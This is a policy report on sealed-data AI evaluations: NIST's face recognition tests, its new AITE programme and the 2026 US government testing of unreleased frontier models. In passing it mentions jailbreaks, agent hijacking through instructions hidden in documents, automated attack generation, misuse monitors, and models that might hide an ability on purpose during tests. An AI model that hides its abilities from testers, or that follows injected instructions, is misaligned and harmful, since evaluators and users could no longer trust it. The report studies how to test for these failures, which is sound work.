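Dioptra is still available, and its package page lists release 1.0.0 "with on-going improvements and development". But it doesn't seem to be a priority for NIST. In a March overview of its AI work, NIST (2026) described half a dozen testing efforts and didn't mention Dioptra.

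NIST's package page lists the uses it "envisions" for Dioptra by developers, buyers and auditors, but that isn't evidence that any of them use it. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that user feedback had shaped the software, so it must have had some users. No company seems to have published an account of adopting Dioptra like the one Apollo Research published about its move to Inspect.

The timing may have been bad for Dioptra, which was developed around image classification, because by 2024 many firms wanted to test chatbots. Firms also get little to show customers, since NIST neither checks nor publishes the results. For example, a start-up that reports 80% accuracy under attack has itself chosen the attack, the images and the defence.

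### How NIST tests face recognition software

NIST's face tests used sealed photographs as early as 2006. NIST used to hold a test every two to four years, but the technology improved so fast that companies asked for more frequent tests, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Since 2017 developers have been able to submit software at any time. The programme was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023 and is now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. NIST doesn't charge for it. *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), for instance, was free and open to developers worldwide.

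A developer first adapts its software to NIst's published interface and runs it on a set of validation images. Someone with authority to sign for the developer signs a paper agreement, attaches business cards and posts it to NIST in Maryland. The developer then compiles the software, including the trained model, into a form that computers can run but people can't easily read. It encrypts the compiled software and sends it to NIST.

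According to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, NIST next runs the validation images to check that its machines produce the same outputs as the developer's. It then times the software, runs the full test and publishes a report. If the software crashes or is too slow, NIST asks the developer to fix it and resubmit.

The software may not contact any server, because it could send the photographs back to its developer. If NIST detects an attempt, it stops all of that developer's tests and deletes its reports.

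| | Developer | NIST | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software | Sees everything | Sees the compiled version | Sees nothing |
| The sealed photographs | Sees nothing | Sees everything | Sees nothing |
| The scores | Sees everything | Sees everything | Sees everything, with the developer's name |

Specialists can partly reconstruct a program from its compiled version, so the developer also has to trust NIST. Under its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), NIST protects the software as proprietary information, uses it only for the test and doesn't share it without permission.

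In return, the developer gives up control of the result. Developers cannot take part anonymously, and they can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives the software. These terms are much stricter than those of Singapore's sandbox, where firms must publish a case study but can keep their scores private.

### What the scores mean

In a verification test, the software compares two photographs, such as a traveller's face and a passport picture, and gives them a similarity score. It declares a match if the score reaches a threshold *T*. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?* describes the two error rates that NIST measures. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that the software rejects, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of pairs of different people that it accepts:

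FNMR(*T*) = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ *H*(*uᵢ* − *T*),

FMR(*T*) = (1/*M*) Σ *H*(*vᵢ* − *T*).

Here the *uᵢ* are the scores of *N* genuine pairs, the *vᵢ* are the scores of *M* pairs of different people, and *H* is 1 if the number in its brackets is zero or more and 0 otherwise. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but rejects more genuine travellers, so NIST compares algorithms' FNMR at a fixed FMR. The first algorithm that the company Iris ID entered had an FNMR of 0.0108 on border photographs at an FMR of one in a million, so it would reject about 11 in 1,000 genuine travellers.

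Few firms could measure this well on their own. Photographs of 1,000 people make 499,500 pairs of different people, so at an FMR of one in a million a firm would expect half a false match, which is too few to estimate the rate. Searching a database is more demanding, because at the same rate a search among 12 million people would produce about 12 false matches. The software therefore needs a much stricter threshold. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports a 2018 test of such searches that used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people.

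### Why hundreds of developers take part

NIST's 2018 evaluation covered 127 algorithms from 39 developers. In 2022, Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT?* reported that 296 developers had submitted 814 verification algorithms since 2017, and 105 had submitted 369 for searching databases. Developers of verification algorithms submitted nearly three each on average. Some presumably submitted only one, but the average shows plenty of repeated use, which is rare among government-backed tools.

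More recent counts differ. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* put the number of verification algorithms at more than 350. Neurotechnology, a participating company, says there are 451 in NIST's summary table, which lists one per developer.

One explanation is that buyers read the published rankings. Biometric Update describes a NIST evaluation as "table stakes" for many public and private contracts, and sometimes an explicit requirement. Customers consult NIST's fingerprint tests when they choose systems for passports and elections, the supplier TECH5 reported in Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*. Companies also advertise their face recognition results, which suggests that customers care about them. ROC (2025) promoted itself as the leading American developer, and Idemia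 publicised that it came first in most of the database searches, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026).

All of this evidence comes from suppliers and the trade press, not from buyers. Many participants have no first-place result to advertise. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that an algorithm from the security company Entrust ranked 178th in one category in January 2026, up from 289th. Entrust's willingness to let NIST publish such a rank under its name suggests that buyers are not only interested in the winner.

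Companies probably take part mainly because buyers want NIST results, but I expect buyers to use those results more as an entry requirement than to pick the top-ranked algorithm. A contract might require only that NIST has tested the software, or that its error rate is below some limit, and the 178th-best algorithm could easily qualify. Developers also get a free measurement on photographs they couldn't collect themselves. That may be the main attraction for universities, which can take part without having a product to sell.

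NIST ranks algorithms in several categories, which also helps firms. ROC's algorithm came fourth at matching pairs of mugshots but 14th at matching visa photographs with faces turned well to the side, so ROC could advertise the better result. A firm that uses AI Verify can also choose a flattering measure, but NIST publishes ROC's other ranks on its website, where buyers can look them up.

### Sealed tests for other kinds of AI

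In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which uses sealed data to test models on a range of tasks (NIST, 2026). It is separate from the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests frontier models.

Firms can take part in AITE as model providers, which submit a model, or as data providers, which supply unpublished data and a task and learn how leading models perform on it. The second role could suit deployers. For example, a hospital with thousands of unpublished scans could find out which model reads them best without building a test. But NIST will initially choose data providers by how easy their tests are to add and how much impact they might have, so the small lender's chatbot questions would probably have to wait.

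The first three tests all use images. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives their sizes, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives an unnamed example model's scores, where lower is better.

| Test | What the model receives | What it must answer | Trials | Example model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | An image of measurements from quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | The probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | 0.27 |
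| Genomics | An image of DNA sequencing data and a list of supposed genetic variants | Whether the whole list is correct | 10,000 | 0.56 |
| Public safety | Three frames from a scripted video | Whether they show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.069 |

On the first two tests the example model did worse than guessing. The quantum score is the mean squared error in the three probabilities. A model that always answered one-third for each would have an error of at most

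[(2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²] / 3 ≈ 0.22.

The genomics score is the average of the rates at which a model wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects lists. A model that accepted every list would have error rates of 100% and 0%, giving it a score of 0.5. The example model is open-source and dates from autumn 2025, so its scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

The public safety score is harder to interpret. In the test's specification, NIST (2026) defines it as the miss rate plus β times the false alarm rate. It makes a false alarm 20 times as costly as a miss and assumes that 1% of cases are emergencies, so

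β = 20 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 1,980.

A single false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66 to the score, so the example model, which scored 0.069, raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the emergencies. It seems odd to treat a dispatcher's wasted minute as 20 times worse than an emergency that nobody notices. NIST may have swapped the penalties for the two errors by mistake. In that case β should be about 5, and a score of 0.069 could include some false alarms.

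To submit a model, a firm contacts NIST, signs a participation agreement and connects the model through an API. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect models and data as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified. It tests models in the order they arrive and publishes the scores under each model's name. NIST doesn't specify in the FAQs whether a firm must hand the model over or can keep it on its own servers, which could let the firm see the test questions.

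The evaluation period began in August 2026, and on 14 August the results page listed only the example model. NIST plans to accept very few outside models in the first of the programme's four phases, so the short list isn't a sign of failure. But NIST may find it harder to attract firms to AITE than to its face recognition tests. An airport that buys face recognition software can use NIST's scores directly, whereas hardly anyone chooses a general-purpose model for its skill with quantum dots. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually, and some should matter more to ordinary buyers.

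### Why sealed data make a test sounder

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a model that trained on the test questions to a student who has already seen the exam paper. Suppose model A can answer 70% of unfamiliar questions but has memorised 40% of a public test. Its score is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%.

Model B can answer 78% of the questions and has memorised nothing, so it scores 78%. A buyer relying on the public test would choose Model A, although B is eight points better on new questions. The buyer can't correct for this without knowing how much each model has memorised.

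NIST created or collected the data for AITE's first three tests in April 2026, so a model from 2025 can't have trained on it. Later models could train on the data if NIST didn't keep it secret.

Keeping test data secret is less useful if developers can submit as often as they like, because they can keep whichever version happens to score well. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, to a sealed test of 500 questions. Chance typically moves each score by about 1.3 points, and the best of the 20 scores will on average be about 2.5 points too high. NIST accepts one face recognition submission every four months, partly to limit such tuning, so 20 attempts would take more than six years. The face tests also use so many photographs that chance affects the scores less. AITE has only 641 quantum images, and NIST's road map for the programme sets no limit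 on repeat submissions, though the participation agreement might.

Because NIST controls the data and the results, firms also cannot report selectively. In 2019 NIST published a study of how error rates differed between demographic groups in nearly 200 face recognition algorithms from nearly 100 developers. The developers could have run such tests themselves, but they could also have withheld the results.

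*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current ways of testing proprietary AI don't adequately protect both sides, especially evaluators. NIST's face tests protect both sides fairly well, because a developer can put its whole product into one compiled file that NIST can run on isolated machines. The developer of a leading LLM would be much more reluctant to send its weights to anyone. The encrypted trial with Google's Gemini model, which OpenMined coordinated using its software, avoided this problem by hiding the weights from the testers.

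### What firms cannot check

A developer that thinks its score is wrong can't inspect the test. The face recognition company Trueface found that NIST's timings for its software didn't match its own on equivalent hardware. Biometric Update's *Trueface jumps into top ten in genuine face biometric template matching time* reports that the company contacted NIST repeatedly and that its times later improved without a new submission. NIST didn't confirm that the complaints were the reason. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes some slow earlier timings to a software bug, which may explain the change in Trueface's times.

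Trueface could time its own software, but wrong labels would be much harder to detect from outside. If one in 1,000 "genuine" pairs actually shows two different people, a perfect algorithm would appear to have an FNMR of 0.1%, and its developer would never find out why. AITE has the same weakness. Four experts checked the labels in the quantum test, while the genomics test relied on earlier validation work followed only by spot checks. Outsiders have to rely on NIST's account of both.

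NIST also gives developers no training images, but points them to public collections of similar photographs. Grother and colleagues defend this as realistic because customers normally use face recognition software without retraining it on their own pictures.

The data can also become too easy or out of date. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a presentation for ROC, compared the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. Errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs fell by a factor of about 1.5, but accuracy on mugshots barely changed, so the mugshot test no longer distinguished well between newer and older software. Mugshot matching may have reached its limit, or the remaining errors may have come from bad photographs and labels.

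New photographs would help but would make old scores less useful. NIST normally runs only each developer's two most recent algorithms on a new dataset, so a customer still using a three-year-old version may find no score for it on the new data.

NIST can't easily replace its photographs, because other government agencies collect them in the course of their work. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* reports that the photographs show visa applicants, exploited children and people who have been arrested, and that researchers criticised their use without consent. A company that tried to build a rival test from similar photographs would probably face legal trouble.

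Developers therefore depend on NIST's schedule. In August 2025 NIST paused the face tests for a system upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*, so a company whose customer wanted a new NIST score had to wait.

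## Government testing of unreleased frontier models

Government evaluators in the United States and Britain test some frontier models before the public can use them. Developers risk more in these tests than in any other government-backed test, because an unreleased model is among their most valuable secrets. American testing began as a voluntary arrangement with a small civilian office. In June 2026 the White House gave an intelligence agency a central role, and the Commerce Department imposed controls that led one developer to withdraw two models. Since then it has been unclear whether developers take part by choice.

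### What the developers agreed to

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Because so few companies build frontier models, some have almost certainly taken part more than once.

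NIST told its advisers in March 2026 that CAISI's agreements with developers provide "privileged access" to models before and after release. Developers also waive their terms of service so that evaluators can attack a model's safeguards without losing their accounts.

Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous hacking tasks but refuses 95% of such requests. Testers with the ordinary version would see a success rate of

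0.60 × 0.05 = 3%,

while testers with the unrestricted version would see 60%. The higher figure is more relevant if somebody steals the model or finds a reliable way round its safeguards.

CAISI's national security tests cover hacking, chemistry and biology. CAISI also tests whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads. For these tests, it built an imitation of Google's office software containing thousands of files written by LLMs. Another CAISI system generates attacks and keeps improving the ones that work, because a fixed list of attacks tends to make a model look safer than it is.

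CAISI shares its results confidentially with developers so they can improve their safeguards. Other government agencies may also see the results. CAISI chairs a taskforce whose members include the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and cyber operations. Experts from these agencies can join the tests, and the taskforce distributes findings for the agencies to use in their own work.

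In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which built Inspect, relies on similar voluntary cooperation. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. By the following spring, AISI had tested one frontier model before its release, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). It also tested several already public models and found that even basic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) worked on them. AISI published the headline results but identified the models only by colours.

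Some developers have since given AISI deeper access. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models without some of the usual restrictions, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports. In the same announcement, OpenAI said CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An intruder who combined them with a hijacking attack could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A developer might well want such a test even if no government asked for it.

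### The American events of 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld the model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The announcement alarmed Washington, and on June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability and gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

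The order also required a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help to choose. The order ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. The president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority, according to Just Security, a legal journal.

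CAISI meanwhile seemed to lose influence. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining it in. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the administration about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. He asked the administration to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

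On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. It restored them on July 1.

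The administration also pressured other developers. On June 24, Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. Two days later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to this sort of process becoming "the long-term default". OpenAI received approval for a broad launch on July 8.

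On August 3 the White House said that the framework was complete but did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The same day, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, promoted American open-source AI at a conference (Nextgov, 2026, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*). The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and the developer can't recall it.

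Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) says this access could mean using a model on the company's servers, running a copy inside a government system, or using it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba didn't name the companies involved or say whether any had provided an unreleased model.

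The NSA also has its own uses for these models. It was already trying out versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting that Defense One cites. A developer that welcomes testing by NSA experts may still be uneasy about them using its model for espionage. Foreign customers might also wonder what the agency learns from its early access.

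### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. On September 1 it sued four agencies for the records (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). A week later more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

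The government soon released 132 pages, but almost everything in them was blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement with the plaintiff (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

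The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list:

| Record | Pages | Main grounds for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
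| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The 28 messages to developers named the partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. They began the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, so the government was already clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework. The list doesn't identify the developers or show how many models the messages concerned.

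### Whether taking part is still voluntary

Developers' participation in the CAISI evaluations up to May 2026 seems to count as adoption, since they could refuse and at least one fixed its product as a result of an evaluation. Participation since June is harder to classify.

Critics on the left and right have both described the government's approach as de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licence, though no single step created one. The article is openly hostile to President Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the order as de facto licensing and cites the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6.

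Developers also can't opt out of the first stage. Breaking Defense (2026) explains that the NSA can assess any model's hacking ability and doesn't have to tell the developer the result. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, complained that a firm can't see or contest the benchmark used to label its model. The firm can only decline to give early access.

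In the administration's defence, the order creates no penalty for refusing, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A government that believes a model can break into banks and hospitals will want to restrict it whether or not it has a testing programme.

The threat of another ban may not be enough by itself to make a developer cooperate. Suppose an early test delays a launch by five days and a ban would last 19 days, as Anthropic's did. If only lost sales matter, the developer should accept the test if it reduces the chance of a ban by more than

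5 / 19 ≈ 26 percentage points.

That is a large reduction to expect, especially since Anthropic faced export controls despite having a testing agreement with CAISI. But developers have other reasons to stay on good terms with the government. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and other companies have probably noticed.

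Participation since June is weak evidence that developers value the tests, because they have been under political pressure to take part. Some probably do value them, since they get free work from experts with secret information that private testers lack. Stronger evidence would be a developer that keeps submitting models after the pressure ends, or one that refuses without consequences.

### What the law protects

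The executive order requires access to a model to come with "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property, use and disclosure. These rules cover the right subjects, but the details are presumably in the unpublished framework or in private agreements. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on its contract or on older laws.

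The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. Violators face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. But the Supreme Court decided in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies can't sue under this law. They can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing their information unlawfully, but this helps only if they find out before the release.

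FOIA exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. In October, the government used this exemption to withhold the messages about trusted partners, because it had drawn the partners from developers' confidential customer lists. This protected the developers as intended, but also shielded the government from scrutiny.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 adds protection for information about cyber threats that firms share with the government. The administration says GOLD EAGLE, its new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, depends on this law. Protect Democracy (2026) noted in a court brief that the protections would expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed them. The government was still citing the law a month after that date, but a developer deciding whether to share its secrets for years would want more permanent protection.

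In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property, so the government may have to pay if it discloses a secret that it promised to keep. But the payment would rarely make up for the loss, because it wouldn't stop a competitor from using stolen model weights.

These laws mainly restrict disclosure and do much less to stop the government from using what it learns against the developer. If a test shows that a model is very good at hacking, officials could respond with export controls, and no trade secret law would prevent that. A bank that runs Inspect on its own machines doesn't face this risk because its regulator never sees the result.

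The rules for developers that work with two governments are also unclear. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could interfere with AISI's tests, even though CAISI has a cooperation agreement with AISI. Congress could settle some of this by statute. A July bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) has a section on enabling pre-release tests of frontier models.

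### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Developers would probably share much less if everything about the tests became public. A public report that explained how to make a model help with a biological weapon would be dangerous, and one that described an unreleased model's abilities would help competitors. Confidentiality also keeps classified test questions out of later models' training data.

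Neither the public nor the developer can check how reliable the classified benchmark is. Suppose it has 40 hacking tasks, a model completes 30 of them, and the threshold for a covered model is 70%. The model scores 75%, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way, so two equally capable models could easily fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The NSA may well have a better method than this.

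Publishing the threshold would help, though a simple one may be easy to avoid. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* discusses thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. Developers can measure this before training starts, but they can also stay just below the limit or improve a finished model with further training that uses little computing power. The article recommends combining any threshold with tests for dangerous abilities, checks for later changes and reports of incidents.

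Secrecy may also hide favouritism. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports. If officials cleared one company's model in 12 days and held up a similar one for two months, the developer of the delayed model would have no published rule to appeal to. The two dozen organisations that wrote to the White House disagreed on many points but agreed that the government should explain how it reviews models, according to The Next Web.

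Keeping test results confidential also deprives other businesses of useful information. CAISI has published evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, and Senator Budd argued that such research helps companies avoid unsafe products. The small lender can't thoroughly test the LLM behind its chatbot, so it would benefit from knowing what CAISI found. A confidential test may make that LLM safer, but it doesn't help the lender choose between suppliers.

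The government could publish its testing rules without publishing the test questions. NIST already keeps the photographs in its face recognition tests secret but publishes the procedure and scores. For frontier models, the scores might have to stay secret too, at least until the developer has fixed any serious flaws. There seems to be much less reason to withhold who decides, how long a review can take and how a developer can appeal. Some of the seven-page framework may be sensitive, but probably not all of it.

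Private auditors could be another source of information. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, AI labs agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Outsiders will learn little from these audits unless the auditors can publish their conclusions and keep their contracts when those conclusions are unwelcome.

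### How deep a test needs to go

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024, with frontier models in mind, that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A tester who can only send prompts has to guess which ones will defeat the safeguards. Access to the weights makes the search far more efficient, because the tester can calculate which changes to a prompt most increase the chance of a harmful answer.

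White-box testers can also retrain a copy of the model on a few examples. If it then becomes good at a dangerous task, it probably already had most of the necessary knowledge. This matters because a model can score low on a test because it refuses or because the tester didn't find the right prompt, and a black-box tester can't easily tell whether it actually lacks the ability.

The developers' main reply is that the weights are too valuable to share. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards, and no lawsuit can bring them back. Every extra building, computer and employee with access adds to the risk. If each of five outside testers had a 1% chance of losing the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be

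1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

That might be unacceptable for a model capable of serious cyberattacks, and the testers' own work would then have made the world less safe.

Developers can also argue that a black-box test is realistic because most attackers will have only the access ordinary customers have. This is a good argument for testing a chatbot's safeguards. It is weaker when the tester wants to know what would happen if a hostile government stole the model, and it does not hold for open-weight models.

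In practice developers have offered intermediate forms of access that do not require handing over the weights. A version without safeguards reveals much of what a model can do, and the reasoning that OpenAI showed AISI can explain why a safeguard failed. This is probably enough to find many dangerous abilities, but not to rule out a model that hides an ability on purpose. Testers would want to examine the model's internal workings to check for that, and a developer could let them do so through a restricted interface that runs their analysis and returns only the results.

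### Protecting the model and the questions

Most tests through an interface work like ordinary use of a chatbot. The developer keeps the model's weights on its own servers and gives the evaluators an account, perhaps with the safeguards switched off. The developer could read the evaluators' questions, and the evaluators have to trust that they are testing the model it plans to release.

Evaluators can instead work on the developer's premises, where the developer loads the model onto a computer with no outside connection and supervises them as they examine it. This can allow white-box tests without the weights leaving the building, but it puts the test questions on the developer's equipment, which rules out most classified material. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments. If the model runs on government computers there, the questions are safe, but the developer has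 to trust the government with its weights.

A secure enclave, which AISI and Anthropic tried with an old model, is encrypted hardware meant to protect both sides' material. Each side encrypts its own material and sends the key only after the chip has proved which program it is running. That program has to be very limited, because one that could output any text could also output the model's weights.

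*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), a benchmark study of the chips that run many LLMs, found that the chips' secure mode usually slowed a model by less than 7%, and slowed larger models by almost nothing. A ten-hour test would usually take less than about 42 minutes longer.

The hardware is not perfectly secure. In October 2025, researchers showed that they could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000, in an attack called TEE.fail. The attack requires physical access to the machine. Whoever hosts the test has that access, so a developer could use it to obtain the government's test questions, or the government could use it to obtain the developer's model weights. A neutral host or a sealed machine would reduce the risk.

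Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a chip. Before the test, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the model,

*c* = *H*(*w*, *r*),

where *w* is the weights, *r* is a random number and *H* is a function that nobody can practically reverse. The evaluators send a question *x*. The developer runs the model and returns the answer *y* with a proof that weights matching *c* produce *y* from *x*. The evaluators can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. After release, the developer can use the same fingerprint to prove that customers are getting the model that the government tested.

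These proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 500 questions would take about 125 hours, and frontier models are probably far larger. The developer also sees every question. Other cryptographic methods can hide the questions too, but they are even slower.

| Method | Can the developer see the questions? | Can the evaluators copy the weights? | Main drawback |
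|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Yes | No | The evaluators can't verify which model answers |
| Developer's premises | Probably | Only if supervision fails | Unsuitable for most classified questions |
| Government premises | No | Possibly | The developer loses control of the weights |
| Secure enclave | Not without breaking the hardware | Not without breaking the hardware | Both sides must review the program |
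| Cryptographic proof | Yes | No | Very slow for large models |

Enclaves look like the most practical way to protect both sides, but legal agreements and code review hold them back more than computing speed does. These steps slowed the trial with Google's Gemini model, and if they took two months for every model, they wouldn't fit into a 30-day window before release. A government and a developer could approve one testing program in advance and reuse it, reviewing it again only when it changes. In March 2026, NIST announced a research collaboration on evaluations that meet the requirements of developers, data owners and testers, which may help. Until this kind of testing is routine, most tests will probably go through an interface, and evaluators will have to trust the developer not to read the questions.
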